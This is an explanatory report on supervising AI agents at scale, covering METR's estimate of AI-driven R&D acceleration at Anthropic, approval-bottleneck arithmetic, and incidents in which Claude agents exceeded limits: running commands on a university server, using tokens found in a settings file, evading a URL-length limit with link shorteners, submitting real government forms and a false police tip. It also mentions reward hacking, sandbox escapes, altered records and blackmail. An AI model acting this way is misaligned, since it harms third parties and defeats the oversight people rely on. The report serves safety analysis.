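Single projects can be unusually well suited to agents, so evidence from a whole company is useful. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on about 11 weeks with internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the data covered model training, computing power and the scores of unreleased models, and METR also interviewed staff.

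METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible. One of the main measurements, an index that combines the models' scores on many benchmarks, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

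METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it stressed that this estimate was very uncertain. If it is right, Anthropic's pace would have risen by only about 20% without AI.

The measure covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in messier work. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow. But the pace could rise further if AI takes over more of the research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also mentions disagreements within METR's team.

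Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing parts include the analysis of what might slow progress. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify.

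Anthropic's researchers told METR that research advanced mainly through people working with AI, and that fully autonomous contributions were still minor, although there were signs that this would soon change. Most of the doubling therefore did not require fully autonomous research, though it probably took agents with a good deal of freedom, since Anthropic's staff were unlikely to be approving every command. The doubling also illustrates the danger of faster capabilities research.

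In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. The answers could still be compatible with the company as a whole working about twice as fast. That would happen if AI made people 12 times faster at just over half of their work and no faster at the rest. Any further speedup would then depend largely on the work that AI had not made faster.

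### One person, four agents or a thousand

Approval is part of that slow remainder. Suppose that each agent takes ten actions a minute and a person needs 20 seconds to answer a request. Both rates are assumptions. In the snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, 720 needed to leave the sandbox, and only three reached a person when an automatic reviewer handled the requests. The number of agents that one person can serve is

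N = 60 / (actions per minute × share of actions needing a person × seconds per request)

With 720 requests per 10,000 actions, this gives 60 / (10 × 0.072 × 20), or about 4.2.

| Arrangement | Human time per hour of one agent's work | Agents per person | People needed for 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 200 minutes | 0.3 | 3,333 |
| Sandbox, person approves exits | 14.4 minutes | 4.2 | 240 |
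| Sandbox, automatic reviewer | 3.6 seconds | 1,000 | 1 |

If the agents on the Fermat project had asked to leave their sandboxes as often as Codex did, 240 people would have had to answer requests without a break for 28.7 hours.

Agents usually stop while they wait for an answer, so when one person supervises too many, most of them sit idle. A person who takes 20 seconds per request can answer 180 an hour, which is enough to keep about four agents working, whether the team has ten or a thousand. Even a team of four loses time, because requests sometimes arrive together. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and varying answer times, each of the four agents would work only about 70% of the time.

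These estimates depend on the assumed rates. An agent that trains models spends long periods waiting for results. If it averaged one action a minute, one person could approve exits for about 42 such agents. The figure of a thousand is probably too optimistic, because the three requests that reach a person are those that an automatic reviewer refused and the agent could not work around. If each took five minutes to understand, one person could cover about 67 agents.

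Mistakes by the automatic reviewer also add up. A thousand agents, each taking ten actions a minute, take 600,000 actions an hour. If the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of them, the rate Anthropic published for Claude Code in March, it would stop 2,400 harmless actions every hour. If people spent 20 seconds on each, the work would keep 13 of them busy. In a team this large, a blocked agent therefore needs to look for another approach by itself, as Claude Code's agents usually do.

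### How many agents people manage now

Most people still work with one agent at a time. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied how people used Codex, mostly for software, in the week before June 11, 2026. It counted agents as simultaneous if they worked in separate conversations and overlapped for more than 30 seconds.

About two thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran agents in parallel during that week, and most of the rest never ran more than two at once. At OpenAI, only 10.7% of users never ran more than one agent at once, and 28.6% had five or more running at some point. The authors work for OpenAI or were paid contractors, and they describe the company as unusually favourable to agents, with no limits on how much staff can use them.

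OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile of agent use accumulated about 71 hours of agent work in a day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock. At the rates assumed above, approving the exits from that work by hand would take 17 hours a day, so these employees can't be approving everything themselves. If an automatic reviewer handled most of the exits, approving the rest would take about four minutes a day. The typical employee is far from that limit, with agents running for 2.5 hours on the day measured.

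### When an agent should ask

An agent may interrupt a person to ask for information, such as which time zone a sales report should use, as well as for permission. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026) models several agents that share one person. Each agent lacks one piece of information, which may be in old records. In each period, it can search the records or work on other parts of its task. It can also send the person a question and keep working. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

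Every failed search makes another one less promising. Let p be the chance that the records contain the answer, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failures, the chance that the next search succeeds is

q(k) = p × α × (1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p × (1 − α)^k)

An agent that has finished its other work and sent its question should keep searching, while the person is unavailable, as long as

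q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

Here η is the cost of the person's time to answer, w is the cost of each period of delay, a is the chance that the person is available in a given period, and c is the cost of a search. A successful search spares the person from answering and avoids an average wait of 1/a periods.

In one of the paper's examples, p is 0.6, α is 0.5, w and η are 1, a is 0.5 and c is 0.1, so the expression in brackets is 3. The first search has a 30% chance of success and is worth 0.9, well above c. After four failures, the chance is about 4% and another search is worth 0.13. After five, the chance is about 2% and another search is worth 0.07, which is less than c, so the agent should stop searching and wait.

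An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask a person for an answer earlier than one with no other work. It can continue that work while the person replies, whereas searching for the answer itself would take time away from it. Wang and colleagues therefore warn against judging agents only by how rarely they ask.

Answering the most urgent question first is also not always best. In another example, task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer itself. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has only a 10% chance. With only these two tasks, the person should help A first. If there is also a third task that only the person can resolve, she should help B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving her free for the third task. Wang and colleagues prove that no method of scoring each task separately can always give the right order.

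Their own method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the best possible and 18% to 31% below that of three common rules. The model assumes that the person answers correctly and that the system has accurate probabilities of finding the information. It also covers only questions from agents trying to do what the user wants, so ranking questions would not help if an agent hid a problem instead of asking about it.

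### Reviewing the results

Even when approvals are automated and questions are well timed, people still have to judge the finished work. If each agent produces one result an hour and a person needs ten minutes to review it, one person can keep up with six agents. An automatic reviewer may raise the number of agents whose approvals one person can handle from four to a thousand, but that person still has time to check the results of only six.

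In the Fermat project, Lean removed nearly all of this work. A person reading 1,000 lines an hour, an optimistic guess for difficult mathematics, would need 13,000 hours to read the August proof, or more than six working years. Instead, two independent programs checked it, and one of them confirmed that the theorem matched the statement in Lean's mathematical library. This matters because a valid proof of the wrong statement would be useless. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Anthropic that checking AI-generated mathematics without such tools is typically "an extremely costly human-led process".

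Johnston and colleagues report that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much text with Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026 as in November 2025. Much of that was presumably intermediate work that nobody needs to read, but people cannot have increased their careful reading fiftyfold. In software, Demirer and colleagues had already found that releases grew much less than the amount of code. A discussion of a model by Thomas Kwa, who studies how much AI speeds up researchers, raises the possibility that easier coding lets a company test more ideas without making good ones any more common.

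Tight restrictions may now prevent more useful work than they used to, because they hold back agents that could do much more. Or they may prevent less than the size of these teams suggests, because work that nobody has reviewed is worth less than it appears. The following table uses the rates assumed above to estimate useful output, measured in hours of agent work per hour of human time. It also assumes that a person with a chat assistant produces the equivalent of half an hour of agent work per hour.

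| | A program checks the results | A person reviews the results |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic reviewer for exits | 1,000 | 6 |
| Person approves exits | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| Retained benefit of human approval | 0.004 | 0.36 |

Requiring human approval loses almost the entire gain when a program checks the results, but over a third of the gain remains when a person has to review them: (2.5 − 0.5) / (6 − 0.5) = 0.36. The figure of 1,000 also assumes that every additional agent contributes as much as the first, which Naam's argument makes doubtful for hard problems. Both conclusions can therefore be right, for different kinds of research.

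Machine-learning research falls in between, because its results can often be scored automatically, but agents can exploit the scores. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of their agents' methods. At that rate, if a thousand agents each produced one result an hour, about 24 results every hour would involve cheating. Reviewing a random 5% of the results would catch about one of them and take over eight hours of human time for each hour the agents worked.

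A laboratory can instead concentrate its review on the results it plans to use. Chen and colleagues' agents tried 1,601 methods, and reviewing each for ten minutes would take about 267 hours. Spending an hour on the best method for each of the ten behaviours would take ten hours. This works well if cheating methods rarely rank first, as with the eight disguised ones in that experiment. If one did rank first, the reviewer would still have an hour to find the cheating.

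## What real incidents show about each restriction

The agents that cheated in the sycophancy experiment harmed only their own leaderboard, but an agent with access to the live web can take the same kind of shortcut on somebody else's computer. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes cases in which Claude did this during tests and the company's own work. Most of the tasks involved filling in forms or looking up data, so the cases are better evidence about online research than about model training.

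### What Claude did on real websites

Anthropic sorts the cases into four groups, in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, bypassed a token or fee requirement to reach data, or used link shorteners to get around a limit on one of its tools.

Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes one evaluation in which Claude Mythos Preview tried to use a university's public analysis tool and got an error. The model then found a flaw elsewhere on the site, used it to run commands on the university's server, and completed its calculations there.

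In another, an unreleased research model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, it went to the real website and submitted the real form. This happened several times in the same evaluation, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*. Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police* reports that Claude submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website, and these forms may be among them. The applications were incomplete, and the department never processed them. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission, but it submitted several forms because it expected one more confirmation page.

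Claude Mythos 5 was trying to work out where a photograph was taken and sought data from a local government's property map, but its ability to click through web pages was restricted. It found working access tokens in a settings file that the map sends to every visitor's browser, and used them to get the data directly from the server. In a similar case outside testing, Mythos 5 was working for an Anthropic researcher and used a state agency's public token to query a database without paying.

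The link shorteners let the agent get around a limit on the length of addresses that some of Claude's web tools could fetch. Anthropic had set the limit to block unwanted actions such as injection attacks. A shortener provides a short address that redirects to a longer one, so the agent could reach the longer address without exceeding the limit.

Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task as given. Many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, although some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies, and the company briefed the White House.

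### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

One of the cases does not fit that description, because nothing blocked the agent. On the evening of July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. It left the name and contact fields blank. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone.

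According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention other forms. A list of forbidden actions covers only the dangers its writer thought of. A list of permitted actions is safer because an oversight usually leaves the agent unable to do something useful.

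The tip went to spam and never reached investigators, but Anthropic had no control over that. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when the company told them, and then found it in the website's records. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after Claude sent it, and notified the department on October 7. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic itself was unaware of the tip for 72 of those 81 days. The company then ended the testing process and added a validation step for future tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

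### How Anthropic found the cases

Anthropic found the cases by reviewing transcripts of what its agents had done. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, a Japanese trade article, reports that the review began in July with cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic later extended the review to tests on live websites, internal use and training environments.

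An agent-run search of transcripts can miss incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that one such search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The search had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed these transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth incident from the previous January.

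It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million matches. The review found the same four serious incidents and no others. Spending one minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts would take a person about 153,000 hours, or nearly 80 working years. At this scale a company has to rely on automated review, which in this case meant using one version of Claude to look for misbehaviour by other versions.

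### Switching off the internet

Anthropic had already suspended live internet access for cybersecurity tests and some other internal evaluations that it considered high-risk. After the October findings, it extended the suspension to all its internal evaluations. The suspension will last until Anthropic has confirmed that its security and monitoring reliably catch this sort of behaviour.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what Anthropic loses through the suspension. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. Developers typically run public web-search benchmarks on the live internet, so Anthropic has probably lost some ability to compare its models with competitors'. Offline tests may also understate what a model can do, since some agents, such as the one Miao and colleagues tested on proofs, do better with live web access.

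Slightly more is known about how some earlier pauses delayed work. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for unreleased models for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by then, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or a better monitor.

The suspension covers only evaluations, so it would not have prevented the case in which Mythos 5 was working for a researcher. For internal use, Anthropic relies on new measures that detect and block such behaviour. These are active in most of its evaluations and in most staff use of agents built on its leading models.

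### Which restriction would have stopped each action

The judgements in this table are the author's, not Anthropic's. They assume that the network is really off and that a person reads each approval request.

| What Claude did | Approval of each action | No network | Narrow tool set | Shorter pieces of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent a false tip to the police | Probably stopped | Stopped | Stopped, if no tool could submit forms | Not stopped, but found sooner |
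| Submitted a real government form | Probably stopped | Stopped | Stopped, if the tool opened only the practice copy | Only the repeats stopped |
| Ran commands on a university's server | Perhaps stopped | Stopped | Stopped, if the tool could only fill in the analysis page | Perhaps stopped |
| Took map data with tokens it had found | Probably not stopped | Stopped | Stopped, if no other tool could contact the server | Perhaps stopped |
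| **Legitimate work also lost** | Large unattended tests | Research on live pages | Useful steps nobody planned for | Long unattended runs |

Human approval works best when the request makes the danger obvious. Most people would probably refuse to let an agent send the police a made-up murder tip if the prompt plainly described it. A request to a map server looks like any other, and the person would have to know where the token came from to recognise the danger. ITmedia reports that Anthropic runs evaluation tasks hundreds or thousands of times to find rare behaviour. If a test had 1,000 runs of 50 actions each, and a person spent eight seconds on every action, approving them all would take 111 hours. Requiring human approval would therefore rule out the testing that reveals rare misbehaviour.

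Cutting off the network would have stopped every action in the table, but it would have hindered some tasks much more than others. The government-form test was supposed to use a practice copy anyway, so it would have lost nothing. Example tasks also work nearly as well on saved pages as on live ones. The university calculation could have been done offline only if someone had installed suitable software beforehand. Working out where a photograph was taken depends on looking things up, so that task would have lost most of its value unless the agent had a large stored collection of maps.

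A narrow tool set preserves more of the agent's useful work, provided that the agent can't get around it. Mythos 5 could not click freely through the property map, but it could still contact the server behind the map. The limit on the length of web addresses failed in a similar way, because an outside service could turn a permitted request into a forbidden one. Designers therefore have to consider what narrow tools can reach as well as what they do. A tool that returned search results from a stored index and could not fetch arbitrary addresses would have prevented all four actions. It would also have prevented the agent from using online databases and calculators, which many scientists need.

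Assigning work in shorter pieces would not have stopped the police tip, since submitting a form takes seconds. But if somebody had reviewed each day's submissions that evening, Anthropic would have known about the tip within about a day instead of after 72 days. In the government-form test, a check after the first run could have prevented all the later submissions. The university case took several steps, so a person might have caught it partway through, but only if a review fell between the error message and the first command.

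A less restrictive precaution, checking beforehand that the task can be completed, would have removed the reason for many of the workarounds. Anthropic now asks outside testers of its unreleased models to confirm that each cybersecurity challenge is solvable, because an agent with an impossible task often looks for another way to complete it. The same check on the government-form test might have revealed that the practice copy sometimes failed to load. Checking takes staff time and would not have prevented the police tip, but it does not stop the agent from doing anything useful.

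### A sandbox has to be tested and watched

The "no network" column is the strongest in the table, but only if the sandbox works. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test got out of their isolated environments and into outside systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A laboratory therefore has to test a sandbox before relying on it and monitor it while agents work inside.

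In the four incidents that Anthropic found in its cybersecurity tests, the models could reach the internet without breaking out of anything, because the outside partner that built the tests had left them connected by mistake. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic suspects that the models interpreted evidence of real systems in a way that let them keep believing this.

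The company concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, where it needed several. Its recommendations to outside testers now include:

- Check before every evaluation that the network is closed.
- Have the model try to escape beforehand, under close human supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. Tell it to stop and report if it succeeds.
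- State in the prompt what the agent may do, and phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" remains a clear rule if the network turns out to be open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and stop the run if it goes beyond its limits.

Anthropic also looked for escapes in recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. It found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had exploited several configuration mistakes, though none led to harm outside the sandbox.

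A sandbox does not protect against a connection opened on purpose. In a separate cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5, which had deliberately been given internet access, took a series of unauthorised actions online.

### Dangers that remain when every limit works

The four restrictions do little about harmful knowledge in an agent's answers, because a person can act on those answers without the agent's help. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it tested how well people could plan tasks related to biological weapons. The model raised participants' success rate 2.5-fold, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*. This result was just below the threshold for Anthropic's stricter safeguards, which the company applied anyway. Anthropic found that a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, gave limited assistance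 towards chemical weapons in tests, according to Upstox's *Claude AI model showed signs of covert sabotage* (2026).

Success in a planning test is far from making a weapon, but a sandbox or an approval prompt would not have changed either result, since the model only had to write text. Anthropic's stricter safeguards instead try to block dangerous answers. A very narrow system such as AlphaEvolve avoids most of this risk because it returns only programs for a problem that somebody has already defined, but a general research assistant would lose much of its value if it could not explain chemistry or biology.

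Flawed research can also leave a sandbox when a person accepts the result and acts on it. For example, Liu and colleagues found invented numbers in some accepted papers, even though the network had been switched off during experiments.

An agent can also distort research deliberately. Recent case studies by Anthropic include agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. These are examples for building tests, so they do not show how common the behaviour is. The transcript case is particularly relevant to safety research, where agents often help label examples of good and bad behaviour. An agent could change a few labels without using a forbidden tool or network connection, and a person approving each edit would have to reread the transcripts to notice.

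Human reviewers at Anthropic have also let flawed work through. Automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, the tasks on which the company trains its models by trial and error, but in some cases reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. This is the same weakness as a careless approval, but it affects the next model as well as the current project.

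Restrictions on access do even less to slow capabilities research, because an agent can improve a model inside a closed sandbox that has good data and processors. METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, even though people were still directing most of the research.

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. In April it stopped all changes to those environments for about a month, and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks or scoring that a model could cheat. Human review was one of the bottlenecks, so tighter approval rules alone would have lengthened the queue. Halting changes gave reviewers time to catch up.

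### Monitoring and training as further layers

The usual reply is that access limits need other safeguards. They are supposed to contain an agent while a monitor looks for misbehaviour and training makes it less likely. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded to the October report by saying that companies should assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start. He also wants an authorised person to be able to stop the model partway through a task.

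Some evidence suggests that monitoring helps. Anthropic tested its new measures on the cases it had reported, and they blocked every one. But the company already knew about these cases when it built the measures, so the result is only weak evidence that they would stop new workarounds. The result also doesn't show how much harmless work the measures interrupt. The evidence is broader for Claude Code's automatic reviewer, which caught far more dangerous commands than people did and had a lower rate of serious harm than manual approval in flagged coding sessions.

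The case for training is based on a more informative experiment, in which Anthropic deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments where models could cheat. It then tested the model on simulated tasks, using another language model to simulate every tool. The retrained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated companies. It would also tamper with its own scoring, and it would give advice on making biological weapons when a grader would reward it for doing so. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

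The comparison included the same model before and after training, so it is good evidence that faulty training can cause dangerous behaviour in an agent. The model's advice on weapons got worse along with everything else, which suggests that training can address a danger that access limits cannot. The comparison is weaker evidence that good training makes an agent safe. Anthropic had been filtering out faulty environments for months, but its models still broke into real systems and submitted real forms. The company believes that flaws it failed to remove were partly responsible. In one of the July incidents, an unreleased model stopped its attack when it identified the target as a real organisation. Anthropic found this encouraging but not enough to support a conclusion.

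Adding layers reduces risk most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose an agent attempts something harmful in one run in 100, and a monitor misses one attempt in ten. If the sandbox fails independently of the monitor and lets through one attempt in 20, harm gets out in one run in 20,000. If the sandbox instead fails every time the monitor does, harm gets out in one run in 1,000.

Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents were closer to the second situation. The testers had turned off the models' usual safeguards to measure their full abilities, which was reasonable only if the environment was closed. The models' prompt also described it as closed. It was not, and that one mistake undermined the sandbox, the instructions and the reason for running without safeguards. Human approval may add little for a different reason, since people in Anthropic's test caught hardly any dangerous commands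 that the automatic reviewer had missed.

Monitoring and training can reduce harmful answers and catch some dishonest research, but they do not slow capabilities research. They may speed it up, because a company can give more work to agents it trusts. Anthropic treats speed as a separate problem and says the world would benefit if AI companies adopted a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate their pace, which would require companies and governments to cooperate.
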